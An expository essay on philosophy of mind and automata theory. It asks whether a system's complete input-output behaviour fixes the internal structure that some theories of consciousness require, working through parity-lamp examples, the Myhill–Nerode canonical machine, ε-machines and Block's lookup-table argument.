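# Can input-output behaviour fix the structure that matters for consciousness? Lookup tables, unfolded systems and the canonical machine

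## The question and the ideas it needs

Since the 1950s, philosophers of mind and computer scientists have asked how much can be inferred about a system's inner workings from its behaviour. The answer matters because, according to several theories, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. If two systems can behave identically but differ in this respect, a purely behavioural description omits what matters for consciousness under those theories.

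Three small devices each receive a stream of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. Each has a lamp that should be on whenever the number of 1s so far is odd.

The first device is a recurrent circuit with one memory cell and one gate. When a digit arrives, the gate combines it with the cell's contents and writes the result back into the cell, so that a 1 flips the cell and a 0 leaves it alone. The lamp is on when the cell holds a 1. The second device, a feedforward copy of the circuit, has a long row of cells. Each new digit enters the first cell and pushes the older digits one place along, while a bank of gates works out whether the row holds an odd number of 1s. No signal returns to a part it has already passed through. The third device looks up the answer in a table instead of working it out. The table lists every possible sequence of digits with "on" or "off" beside each, and a pointer goes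 to the entry for the sequence so far.

The three devices differ greatly in size. To handle any stream of up to twenty digits, the circuit needs one cell, the row needs twenty cells, and the table needs 2,097,151 entries, including one for the empty stream. At the twenty-first digit, the row loses its oldest digit and the table's pointer finds no entry, but the circuit keeps working. A finite row or table therefore matches the circuit only up to some stream length. If the row and the table were extended without limit, all three devices would always give the same answers, and the question would be whether they are the same machine.

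An engineer who opens the boxes will say they are different machines, but someone who can only enter digits and watch the lamp will never find a difference, and may wonder what calling them different adds.

### Boundary, state and complete behaviour

The person outside the box works at a boundary, which is a fixed set of inputs that a system can receive and outputs that it can give, and ignores everything between them. Computer scientists usually call this an interface. For the lamp devices, the inputs are 0 and 1 and the outputs are on and off. Where to draw a boundary is a choice. If we add a probe that reads the voltage of the circuit's memory cell, the three devices no longer match, because the table has no such cell. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, treat this choice as substantive, since a theorist who picks the inputs and outputs has already decided which interactions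 matter for consciousness.

A system's state, as the term is used here, is whatever about its present condition affects what it will do next. Kanai and Ma give the example of an elevator controller whose condition is "doors open at floor 3, with a request waiting from floor 7". From there, the close button may shut the doors, the alarm button may start emergency mode, and the elevator may next move up. One controller might store that condition in a relay and another in a memory register. If both would respond in the same way to every future sequence of button presses and timeouts, then they are in the same state for anyone who sees only their inputs and outputs.

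The lamp devices behave in this way too. After two digits, the long row may hold 1 and 1, or 0 and 0. These arrangements are physically different, but as long as the row never runs out, the lamp will respond to any later digits in the same way from either one. Merging all such duplicates leaves only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far". The result is the smallest machine with that behaviour, known as the canonical machine. Mathematicians worked out how to construct it in the 1950s.

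All of this depends on a broad notion of behaviour, which covers input sequences that nobody will ever enter as well as those that somebody has. The set of inputs is $I$, the set of outputs is $O$, and the set of all finite input sequences, including the empty one, is $I^*$. A system's complete behaviour is a function $B: I^* \to O$, where $B(w)$ is the output the system would give after the sequence $w$. For the lamp, $B(011)$ is off and $B(01101)$ is on.

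A record of observed behaviour is much weaker. A fourth device that worked like the others for a thousand digits and then stuck at "off" would pass a test of a thousand digits. Better testing cannot always solve this problem. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every automaton by experiment when the number of its states is unknown, even if it always starts from the same state, although a large share of such automata can be identified. Complete behaviour is therefore an idealisation, and Kanai and Ma call it one. Nobody has ever observed the complete behaviour of a brain, but this is no objection to the argument below, which starts by assuming the whole function is given and concerns what would follow.

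The question about the three boxes is one of individuation, which means deciding what counts as the same machine. Two copies of *Middlemarch* can likewise reasonably be counted as one book or two, depending on the rule used. The rule at issue here is the boundary criterion, on which two systems are the same machine exactly when their complete behaviour is the same. Under this rule the three boxes hold one machine, though they hold three under a rule that compares parts lists.

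The engineer sees a difference in wiring. A wiring diagram has a node for each part of a system and an arrow from each part to every part it directly affects. A system is recurrent if some path of arrows leads from a part back to itself, and feedforward if no path does. The lamp circuit has a loop because its cell's content helps determine what the cell holds next. The row of cells has no loop because it spreads its record of the past across separate cells, while the circuit keeps its record in one. Nearly every part of the table is an entry, and the entries do not act on one another.

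### Behaviourism, functionalism and multiple realisability

Analytical behaviourism is a claim about what mental words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, it holds that attributing a belief to someone describes what that person might do in various situations, not an internal condition. But the description still relies on mental words, because someone who believes they have a dental appointment at two o'clock will arrive at two only if they also want to. Hilary Putnam raised a different objection, retold in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). He imagined "super-Spartans", who feel pain as others do but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or admit to it. An analytical behaviourist seems forced to say that they are not in pain.

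Functionalism still defines mental states by what they do, but it also considers what happens inside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines pain by its role, meaning its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. Very roughly, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety and the belief that something is wrong with the body, as well as wincing unless some stronger desire interferes. Putnam's early version modelled the mind on a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "in state S, on receiving input I, go into state S′ and produce output O". Functionalists disagree about how much of a system's internal workings a role has to include. At one extreme, input-output functionalism holds that systems with the same complete behaviour have the same mental properties. Other functionalists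 want the role to include how the parts of a system act on one another, and much of the dispute over the three boxes is about this difference.

Part of functionalism's appeal is that it allows multiple realisability, the possibility that different physical structures have the same mental state. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Putnam argued in 1967 that hunger and pain are also multiply realisable, so no single kind of brain state could be what hunger is. Some philosophers now doubt that nature offers many clear cases. When experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets into the auditory cortex, the animals could still see, but much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex took on some of the anatomy of visual cortex. It is therefore unclear that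 the experiment produced a different structure with the same ability. The lamp devices clearly realise one behaviour in three ways, because they were designed to. It remains open whether realising the same behaviour is ever enough to realise the same mind.

### What four theories ask of the inside

Neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires feedback. In this theory, the first sweep of signals up through the visual system is unconscious, and consciousness begins when signals from higher areas return and interact with the neurons that the first sweep activated. Global workspace theory requires a hub. Specialised unconscious processes compete for access to it, and the hub sends the winning content to all of them. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state, so consciously seeing an apple takes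 a second representation, roughly "I am seeing an apple".

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies an experience with the structure of causes and effects that a physical system has upon itself. Its measure φ (phi) is how much of this self-influence disappears when one cuts the system into parts where the connection between them is weakest. A feedforward system has a φ of zero, so according to IIT it is unconscious, however intelligently it behaves. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out a small case exactly, comparing a recurrent network of four noisy units with a feedforward chain that gives the same outputs with the same probabilities two steps after each input. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits, and the feedforward chain has a φ of zero.

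It is less clear how strictly the other theories require particular wiring. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, group recurrent processing theory with IIT as "causal structure theories", on which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system interact. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that other researchers consider recurrent processing theory compatible with computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations suffices for consciousness, provided that "recurrence" refers to a step in an algorithm and not to a physical loop. Global workspace theory is equally unclear. If the workspace is defined purely as a function, a giant lookup table might implement it. Albantakis asks what behaviour could ever demonstrate that a table contains a workspace, and nobody has supplied a method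 for answering that. These ambiguities matter because the argument that follows applies to a theory only to the extent that the theory places requirements on a system's internal structure.

### The argument in outline

1. Suppose that the boundary alone decides which machine a system is, so that the same complete behaviour means the same machine.
2. A recurrent system, its feedforward copy and a large enough table can all have the same complete behaviour, if the copy and the table may grow without limit.
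3. In that case the three are one machine, the canonical machine, and nothing in which they differ can be a feature of it.
4. They differ in their internal organisation. So nobody can state, in terms of that machine, a theory that ties consciousness to internal organisation.

The third step is compatible with the loop physically existing in the wiring. But a theorist who accepts the first step identifies machines by their input-output behaviour, so the same machine can be built with a loop or without one. That theorist can't then say that the machine is conscious because it contains a loop. The theorist must either stop identifying machines by their input-output behaviour or drop the loop from the theory.

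In their May 2026 paper, Kanai and Ma defend the boundary criterion, arguing that it fixes a system's states without relying on labels that an observer attaches to them. A month later, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), they accept that the criterion makes lookup tables, unfolded systems and recurrent systems equivalent. They judge that it probably misses differences that matter for consciousness, and propose also comparing systems by their responses to internal interventions.

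If the argument works, behaviour at the boundary does not fix internal organisation, so a theory about internal organisation needs a description of the system's internals. It is harder to say how detailed that description must be. Albantakis points out that the whole internal state of two systems can change in the same way from moment to moment while their components interact in very different ways. Describing the overall internal state, rather than just the lamp, may therefore still leave out what matters in IIT.

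The argument does not show that tables are unconscious, because none of its four steps supplies the premise that consciousness depends on something tables lack. Kanai and Ma's point is conditional. If someone holds that the canonical machine settles everything about consciousness, they have to treat a table that realises that machine like any other system that realises it, and anyone who treats the table differently has to name what it is missing.

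The argument also does not favour any of the four theories over the others, or over behaviourism. An input-output functionalist can accept every step and conclude that loops and workspaces never mattered in themselves. Doerig and colleagues use the same pairs of recurrent and feedforward systems to argue that theories like IIT are either false or scientifically untestable. Their argument needs premises about what experiments can measure, whereas the argument here concerns only what counts as the same machine and would hold even if consciousness could be detected perfectly.

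## The smallest machine with a given behaviour (1956 to 1958)

The merging that reduced the lamp to two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", works for any device with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. The mathematics comes from three pieces of work within three years. In 1956, Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* in the Princeton collection *Automata Studies*. In these thought experiments, an experimenter can feed inputs to a machine and watch its outputs but cannot open it. If two internal states would give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, the experimenter can never tell them apart, and can at best recover a reduced machine in which such states count as one.

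The logician John Myhill used the collection for a seminar at Berkeley in the spring of 1957, which Salomaa, in *Myhill, Church and Others*, recalls attending as a student. Myhill's notes, from later that year, took combination locks, cash registers and digital computers as examples. Each has finitely many states and jumps from one to the next, and its state depends only on the state and input immediately before. Myhill admitted that this was an idealisation, which fits a cash register better than a dial telephone. Nerode (1958), in *Linear automaton transformations*, proved a closely related result, and textbooks now refer to the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In 1959 Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, published Myhill's theorem with his permission, together with a simplified version of Nerode's. They treated the machine as a black box and said they cared about what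 it can do, not how it was built.

### States and their futures

A Moore machine consists of a set of states $X$, a starting state $x_0$, a rule $\delta$ for moving between states, and a rule $o$ that assigns an output to each state:

$$S = (X, x_0, \delta, o), \qquad \delta: X \times I \to X, \qquad o: X \to O.$$

The states of the lamp circuit are the two possible contents of its memory cell, 0 and 1, and the starting state is 0. The rule $\delta$ flips the state on input 1 and leaves it unchanged on input 0, and $o$ turns the lamp on in state 1.

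The rule $\delta$ covers one input at a time. Its extension $\delta^*$ covers whole sequences by applying $\delta$ again and again. With $\lambda$ for the empty sequence,

$$\delta^*(x, \lambda) = x, \qquad \delta^*(x, wi) = \delta(\delta^*(x, w), i).$$

If the lamp circuit starts in state 0, the input sequence 110 moves it to 1, then back to 0, and leaves it there, so $\delta^*(0, 110) = 0$.

Every state now has a behaviour of its own, namely the outputs that would follow if the machine started there:

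$$b_x(w) = o(\delta^*(x, w)).$$

The complete behaviour $B$ of the system is the behaviour of its starting state, $b_{x_0}$. Two states are equivalent, written $x \sim y$, when $b_x(w) = b_y(w)$ for every finite input sequence $w$, so the machine's responses to future inputs cannot show which of the two states it was in.

That condition covers infinitely many sequences, but we don't need to try them all for a finite machine with a known table. A procedure that goes back to Moore sorts the states into groups, starting with one group for each output. In each round it separates any two states in the same group that some single input sends to different groups. It stops when a round separates nothing. Two states in the same group then have the same output, and every input sends them both to a common group, so their outputs match under every input sequence. If the machine has $n$ states and at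 least two different outputs, the splitting takes at most $n - 2$ rounds, because it starts with at least two groups, each round adds at least one, and there can't be more groups than states. So if two states differ in behaviour, some sequence of at most $n - 2$ inputs leads to different outputs. As Rosenberg (2006) points out in *State*, the sorting is purely mechanical and requires no understanding of what the machine is for.

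The same method can compare two machines. Sorting the $r$ states of one machine and the $s$ states of the other in a single table shows that the machines have the same complete behaviour if they agree on every sequence of up to $r + s - 2$ inputs. Rabin and Scott had proved a looser limit, based on the product of $r$ and $s$. The faulty device that stuck at "off" after a thousand digits must therefore have more than a thousand states. A tester who knows that a box has fewer than a hundred states can rule out every fault of this kind with sequences of at most 99 digits, though there are a great many such sequences.

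### From a behaviour to a machine

It is also possible to start with no box at all, only the function $B$, and build a machine from it. Suppose a system has already received the sequence $u$. What remains to it is the residual behaviour

$$B_u(v) = B(uv),$$

which gives the output after any further sequence $v$. For the lamp, $B_1$ gives "on" whenever $v$ contains an even number of 1s, because one 1 has already gone in. The residual behaviours $B_0$, $B_{11}$ and $B_{1010}$ are all the same function as $B$ itself. There are infinitely many histories but only two residual behaviours, one for an even count and one for an odd count.

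The canonical machine uses these functions as its states:

- The states are the distinct residual behaviours $B_u$, for all $u$ in $I^*$.
- The starting state is $B_\lambda$, which is $B$.
- On input $i$, the machine moves from $B_u$ to $B_{ui}$.
- The output in state $B_u$ is $B_u(\lambda)$, which is $B(u)$.

The movement rule defines the next state using a history $u$, but many histories can give the same state, so we need to check that the choice of history doesn't matter. Suppose $B_u = B_v$. Then for any continuation $w$, $B_{ui}(w) = B_u(iw) = B_v(iw) = B_{vi}(w)$, so both histories lead to the same next state. The machine also has the required behaviour, because after the sequence $u$ it is in state $B_u$ and outputs $B(u)$.

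In this construction, a state summarises the past, leaving out whatever cannot affect future behaviour. Rosenberg describes a machine's state as the "fragment of its history that allows it to behave correctly in the future".

The canonical machine can need infinitely many states. Rabin and Scott give the example of sequences made up of a run of 0s, a single 1, and a second run of 0s as long as the first. Suppose a lamp is on after these sequences and off after all others. The histories 000 and 00000 leave different residual behaviours, because adding 1000 turns the lamp on after the first but not after the second. Every other length of opening run likewise needs its own state, so no finite machine can produce this behaviour. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite machine for a given behaviour exists exactly when the behaviour has finitely many residual behaviours.

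Myhill's original version sorted histories more finely than Nerode's. For Nerode, two sequences are alike if no continuation distinguishes them. For Myhill, they are alike only if swapping one for the other leaves the output unchanged, whatever comes before and after. A lamp that is off at the start and then shows the latest digit illustrates the difference. The empty sequence and the sequence 0 are alike for Nerode, because the lamp is off after both and would respond identically to any further input. They are not alike for Myhill, because after a 1, adding nothing leaves the lamp on and adding a 0 turns it off. Myhill's test therefore gives three classes where Nerode's gives two. The number of Myhill's classes can grow very fast, and Rabin and Scott derive a limit of $r^r$ for a machine with $r$ states. Nerode's classes yield the smallest machine. Kanai and Ma, who want theories of consciousness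 to describe this machine, say that their construction is closely related to this older work and that only its philosophical use is new.

### Why equal behaviour gives the same machine

The other way to reach the canonical machine starts from a system $S$ that somebody has already built. First discard every state that no input sequence reaches from $x_0$. Then merge the equivalent states among those that remain. If $R_S$ is the set of reachable states,

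$$\mathrm{Can}(S) = R_S / {\sim}.$$

The right-hand side is a quotient, which means that each group of equivalent states becomes a single state. The group containing $x$ is $[x]$.

For the groups to form a machine, all members of a group must agree on their output and on which group each input leads to. Suppose $x \sim y$. The empty sequence settles the output, since $o(x) = b_x(\lambda) = b_y(\lambda) = o(y)$. For the next state, take any input $i$ and any later sequence $w$:

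$$b_{\delta(x,i)}(w) = b_x(iw) = b_y(iw) = b_{\delta(y,i)}(w).$$

The two successors respond the same way to every $w$, so they belong to the same group. The quotient is therefore well defined. In it, $[x]$ outputs $o(x)$ and moves to $[\delta(x,i)]$ on input $i$.

The central theorem is that if two systems $S$ and $T$ have the same inputs and outputs and the same complete behaviour, then $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ and $\mathrm{Can}(T)$ are isomorphic. This means that the states of the two quotients can be paired one-to-one in a way that pairs the two starting states and preserves every output and transition. The quotients therefore differ at most in the names of their states.

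To prove it, take any reachable state $x$ of $S$ and a sequence $u$ that leads to it. Whatever sequence $v$ comes next,

$$b_x(v) = o(\delta^*(x_0, uv)) = B(uv) = B_u(v).$$

The map $x \mapsto b_x$ thus sends each reachable state to a residual behaviour of $B$. Every residual behaviour $B_u$ is included, because the state that $u$ reaches is sent to it. Two states are sent to the same residual behaviour exactly when they are equivalent, by the definition of equivalence. So the groups in $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ correspond one to one with the states of the canonical machine built from $B$. The starting state is sent to $B$. If $u$ leads to $x$, the outputs match because $o(x) = B_u(\lambda)$, and the transitions match because $ui$ leads to $\delta(x, i)$, whose behaviour is $B_{ui}$. The same argument applies to $T$, so both quotients are copies of one machine, which depends only on $B$.

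The proof also shows why this machine is the smallest. Any system with behaviour $B$ needs at least one state for each residual behaviour, because a state can produce only one residual behaviour. Rabin and Scott credit the point to Nerode.

The proof depends on the internals of $S$ only through the functions $b_x$, so it would be the same even if $S$ and $T$ were built on entirely different principles.

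### A register that never shows

Kanai and Ma illustrate the quotient with a four-state machine. It outputs "even" or "odd" according to the number of 1s so far, so it behaves like the lamp.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

If the machine starts in a, the sequence 01101 takes it through b, d, b, a and c. It ends with "odd", which is correct because the sequence contains three 1s.

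Moore's sorting begins with the groups {a, b} and {c, d}, which have different outputs. Input 0 sends both a and b into {a, b}, and both c and d into {c, d}. Input 1 sends a and b into {c, d}, and sends c and d into {a, b}. No input separates the members of a group, so the sorting is already over. Two copies of the machine, one started in a and the other in b, would always be in the same group and would always give the same output. The quotient has two states, E = {a, b} and O = {c, d}:

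| Canonical state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | O | even |
| O | O | E | odd |

Kanai and Ma describe the difference between a and b as an implementation-level distinction that never affects future outputs. This is correct, but it makes a second memory sound like a stray detail. Each state can be written as two bits, the first recording whether the number of 1s so far is odd and the second whether the number of 0s is odd. Then a is 00, b is 01, c is 10 and d is 11. Every entry in the four-state table follows from the rule that a 1 flips the first bit and a 0 flips the second. The output depends only on the first bit.

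The two bits work in the same way, but the first keeps an accurate running record of the 1s in the input and the second keeps one of the 0s. Each bit is a loop, since its next value depends on its present one. The quotient retains the record of the 1s and deletes the record of the 0s only because the first bit is wired to the output and the second is not. If someone attached another lamp to the second bit, all four states would be distinguishable and the quotient would keep them all.

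The deleted distinction also need not belong to any one component. An engineer could store the same four states in a different pair of cells, one that flips on every digit and one that flips only on 0s. The first cell holds the parity of the total number of digits, and the second holds the parity of the 0s. They differ exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so the engineer connects both to a gate that outputs "odd" when they differ. This circuit has the same four-state table as before, under a different coding. In the earlier circuit, the cell that tracks the 0s could be removed without affecting the output, but here removing either cell breaks the device. The quotient erases a distinction between states of the whole system, and whether a single component carries that distinction depends on the wiring, which the four-state table does not include.

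### Loops in the state diagram and loops in the wiring

A state diagram has a node for each state of the whole system and an arrow for each transition, while a wiring diagram has a node for each part. The lamp circuit has one memory cell and two states, so one node in its wiring diagram corresponds to two in its state diagram, and an arrow in one diagram has no particular counterpart in the other.

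Both diagrams can contain cycles, but a cycle in the state diagram doesn't show that the wiring is recurrent, because every finite machine with a transition for each input has a cycle in its state diagram. If a machine with $n$ states starts in any state and receives the same input $n$ times, it passes through $n + 1$ states, counting the one it started in, so at least one of them occurs twice. The path from its first occurrence to its second is a cycle, though it may be just one arrow from a state to itself. Rabin and Scott used the same counting argument to show that any sufficiently long accepted input contains a stretch that one can repeat any number of times without changing the final answer.

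A state diagram can contain a cycle even when the wiring has no loop. A small feedforward device with two cells in a row is an example. Each new digit enters the first cell and moves the older digit to the second, as in the feedforward copy of the lamp circuit, and the lamp shows what the second cell holds. If the cells hold 1 and 0, the input 0 changes them to 0 and 1, and the input 1 then changes them back to 1 and 0. This is a cycle in the state diagram because the system as a whole has returned to an earlier state, although no part has acted on itself.

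The state diagram does carry some information about wiring. In the two-cell row, any two digits replace everything that was there, so the same two digits bring the row to the same state wherever it began. Every finite feedforward circuit built from parts with fixed delays behaves this way, though circuits with longer paths need more digits. But if one copy of the parity machine starts in E and another in O, no input sequence will ever bring them to the same state. So any finite circuit that matches the parity lamp on streams of unlimited length must contain a loop.

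This constraint is quite weak. It does not determine how many loops there are, where they are, or what else they connect to, and it no longer holds if the stream has a maximum length or the row may grow without limit. A system can also contain a loop that its behaviour does not require. If an engineer adds a third cell to the two-cell row, one that flips on every digit and connects to nothing else, the wiring gains a loop but the canonical machine does not change.

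The canonical machine keeps every difference in the past that could still affect an output, and the way each input changes those differences. For the parity lamp this is one bit, and in general a canonical machine with $k$ states needs at least $\log_2 k$ bits of memory. The machine drops registers that never affect an output and modes that no input sequence can switch on. It also drops the division of the system into parts, and therefore the wiring, except where the behaviour requires a loop.

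Some structure is lost before any states are merged. Rabin and Scott explain that a machine may pass through several intermediate conditions between inputs, but they count only the condition in which it is ready for the next input. A device that settles at once can therefore have the same state table as one that runs through a million internal steps per input.

### Causal states

Physicists arrived at a probabilistic relative of this construction. In computational mechanics, a field that studies structure in random processes, two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

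$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_1) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_2).$$

The causal states and the transitions between them make up the ε-machine of the process. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that the ε-machine is the simplest model that predicts as well as possible, and that it is unique. It closely parallels the canonical machine, with probabilities of futures in place of definite outputs.

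A standard example, from Barnett and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), is a stream of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. After a 1, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it has to be 1. Only the last digit matters for predicting what follows, so there are two causal states. The last digit is 1 two thirds of the time, and from this Barnett and Crutchfield calculate that the process stores about 0.918 bits about its past. A biased coin has only one causal state and stores nothing, since earlier tosses don't help predict later ones.

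Kanai and Ma note that an ε-machine usually describes a process that someone observes, whereas their quotient describes a system that someone can act on, and covers its responses to every possible input. They also start from a system's internal states, while computational mechanics typically starts from recorded histories. Barnett and Crutchfield narrowed the difference over inputs by extending computational mechanics to systems that receive them. Their ε-transducer is the nearest counterpart to the canonical machine for systems whose responses are partly random.

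The word "causal" could mislead readers who know it from theories about causal structure in the brain. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use causality in an extremely weak sense, taken from Hume, in which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. They weaken this further to allow for probabilities. A sequence of biased coin tosses has one causal state whether it comes from a coin or from a machine that imitates a coin using thousands of interacting parts.

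## Lookup tables and Block's objection to behavioural tests (1960 to 1981, with later replies)

Philosophers took up machine tables soon after the automata theorists did. Putnam modelled the mind on the machine table of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. The resulting view, machine-state functionalism, which he set out in papers of 1960 and 1967, defines a mental state by its place in the table. In the simplest version, as the philosopher Ned Block describes it in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), each mental state is a total state of the machine, the condition of the whole device at one moment.

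The parity lamp has a small table of this kind. "Odd so far" is the state in which the lamp is on, a 0 changes nothing, and a 1 leads to "even so far". Each state's definition refers to the other, so the table has to define both together. Behaviourists tried to define each mental state on its own, so they could not use joint definitions like these.

A machine-state functionalist need not accept the boundary criterion. The four-state parity machine and its two-state quotient have different tables, so a functionalist who defines states by the tables as written can say that the two machines have different states, even though no sequence of inputs would reveal the difference. Block's best-known argument is against people who would dismiss that difference because they think the right behaviour is enough.

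### The view that Block attacks

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could match in everything they do and would do, even though only one of them is intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. The paper is not about consciousness, so its conclusion extends to consciousness only with a further premise linking it to intelligence.

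Block starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The result therefore depends partly on the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines, picked out keywords such as "father" and returned stock replies, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. To avoid this weakness, Block drops the judge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, and then states the behaviourist view as the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs.

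Because this view refers to a capacity, it avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. Someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has the capacity but does not show it. Intelligence is also harder to fake than pain. A good actor can wince without hurting, but it is hard to see how anything could perfectly fake intelligence in every possible conversation without being intelligent. The capacity also comes close to complete input-output behaviour, restricted to typed conversations of limited length.

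### The string-searching machine

Block then describes a machine that has the capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough for someone to type within an hour. A large and well-funded team picks out those that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up.

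In a second design, the programmers build a tree of replies. They write one reply to each possible opening, then one to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. The tree-searcher makes no random choices, so it has a definite output for every sequence of inputs up to its limit, as the construction of a canonical machine requires.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who edited the 1956 collection that contained Moore's paper. They remarked there that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not our ordinary concept of it. Block later worked the idea out in detail and answered the objections.

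Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for that conversation and put it on the tape. But Block thinks a program with general methods for learning and solving problems could give answers its designers never considered, and its intelligence would then be its own. He compares his machine to a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We learn nothing about Jones's own ability from these games, even though they are brilliant.

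A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, because a person at the other end hears the questions. An opponent could fairly say that the radio has no capacity of its own to reply, so Block needs his machine to differ from it. His programmers finished their work before the conversation began, and no signal from the judge reaches them. The machine itself has the capacity to reply, so it counts as intelligent on the view Block is attacking.

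Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is "of the most elementary sort", not because its programmers came up with the replies. In a footnote, he says it would be just as unintelligent if the same tape had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. He doesn't require intelligent beings to work as humans do. Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent, in his view, and he rules out only processing that lacks a certain richness. He says he wishes he could explain what the richness is, but adds that a counterexample doesn't need the explanation, just as we can reject a definition of life that covers paper clips before we have a better one.

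That is a fair defence of the counterexample. But the footnote makes intelligence depend entirely on how the machine works, and it describes the workings of an intelligent machine only as richer than this one's. A theorist who wants to exclude the table from consciousness likewise needs a more specific account of how a conscious machine would have to work.

Block also extends the machine from conversation to all behaviour. Suppose that Martian eyes deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. Nobody would deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their eyes worked this way. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and record a suitable bodily response to each. The resulting table could control a robot that acts, for a limited time, exactly as an intelligent being would.

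### Response tables, history tables and state tables

The common description of Block's machine as a big table of questions and answers conflates three devices with different abilities. The devices differ in what they use to find the right row.

| Kind of table | What selects the row | Size for the parity lamp | What it can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response table | The current input | No size is enough | Behaviour in which the latest input alone fixes the output |
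| History table | Every input so far | 2,047 rows for up to 10 digits | Any behaviour up to a fixed length, or without limit if the table is infinite |
| State table | A stored state and the current input | 4 rows for streams of any length | With finitely many rows, any behaviour that has finitely many residual behaviours |

A response table cannot run even the lamp, because an input of 0 should sometimes leave the lamp on and sometimes leave it off. It also fails in conversation. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A response table has only one answer to "What's my name?", so it would give the same answer to Pradeep, Fred and Michio.

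Block's machine is a history table. Block describes it as searching on both sides of the conversation so far, but McDermott points out that the judge's side is enough, because in the tree version the judge's inputs determine the machine's replies. An infinite history table is the function $B$ written out row by row, so it can match any complete behaviour.

For the lamp, a history table that covers up to 10 digits needs

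$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{10} = 2^{11} - 1 = 2047$$

rows, counting the empty stream. In 1,024 of them the lamp is off and in 1,023 it is on. The rows that share an output also share a future, as long as we consider the lamp's behaviour without the limit of 10 digits, so all 2,047 collapse into the two canonical states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

The limit matters if we apply the boundary criterion strictly, because only the infinite table is then the same machine as the circuit. A table that goes blank at the eleventh digit has a different canonical machine, with 22 states: one for the empty stream, two for each length from 1 to 10, and one for when the table has run out.

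A state table can handle unlimited streams with very few rows, but it needs somewhere to store the current state. Each lookup gives an output and a new state, which replaces the old one and selects the next row. The stored state therefore forms a loop like the one in the lamp circuit, even though the printed rows never change. A device that uses a history table also has a changing memory, because it must store the conversation so far, or at least its place in the tree. McDermott describes the tree as a finite-state machine that never returns to an earlier state. So the two kinds of table differ in whether separate histories can lead to the same stored state.

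In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar, who defends a form of input-output functionalism, presents a version of Block's machine that is a state table. Pelczar imagines a human body controlled by a computer running an enormous spreadsheet workbook. The first column of each sheet lists the possible states of the body's sense organs. At each moment the computer finds the current sensory state in the open sheet, reads a command to the muscles from the second column, and opens the sheet numbered in the third. The open sheet is the stored state, and the third column holds the rule for moving between states.

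A workbook for the parity lamp needs only two sheets:

| Open sheet | Input | Output | Next sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | off | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | on | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | on | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | off | 1 |

This is the canonical machine, except that it attaches each output to a step instead of a state. If the third column never led two histories to the same sheet, the workbook would be Block's tree. Pelczar's description allows either arrangement, and the two affect Block's argument quite differently. Block's remark about the pun relies on somebody having thought of each reply in its place. Somebody wrote all four rows of the lamp's table, but nobody has thought of its answer to a particular stream of a million digits. Block's other objection, that the processing is elementary, still applies to the workbook, which works only by lookup. But we can write any finite-state machine as a table of this form,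 including the machine tables with which Putnam proposed to describe minds. To use the objection against state tables, a critic has to explain why looking up the next state differs from reaching it in some other way, and the difference must lie in something the state table leaves out.

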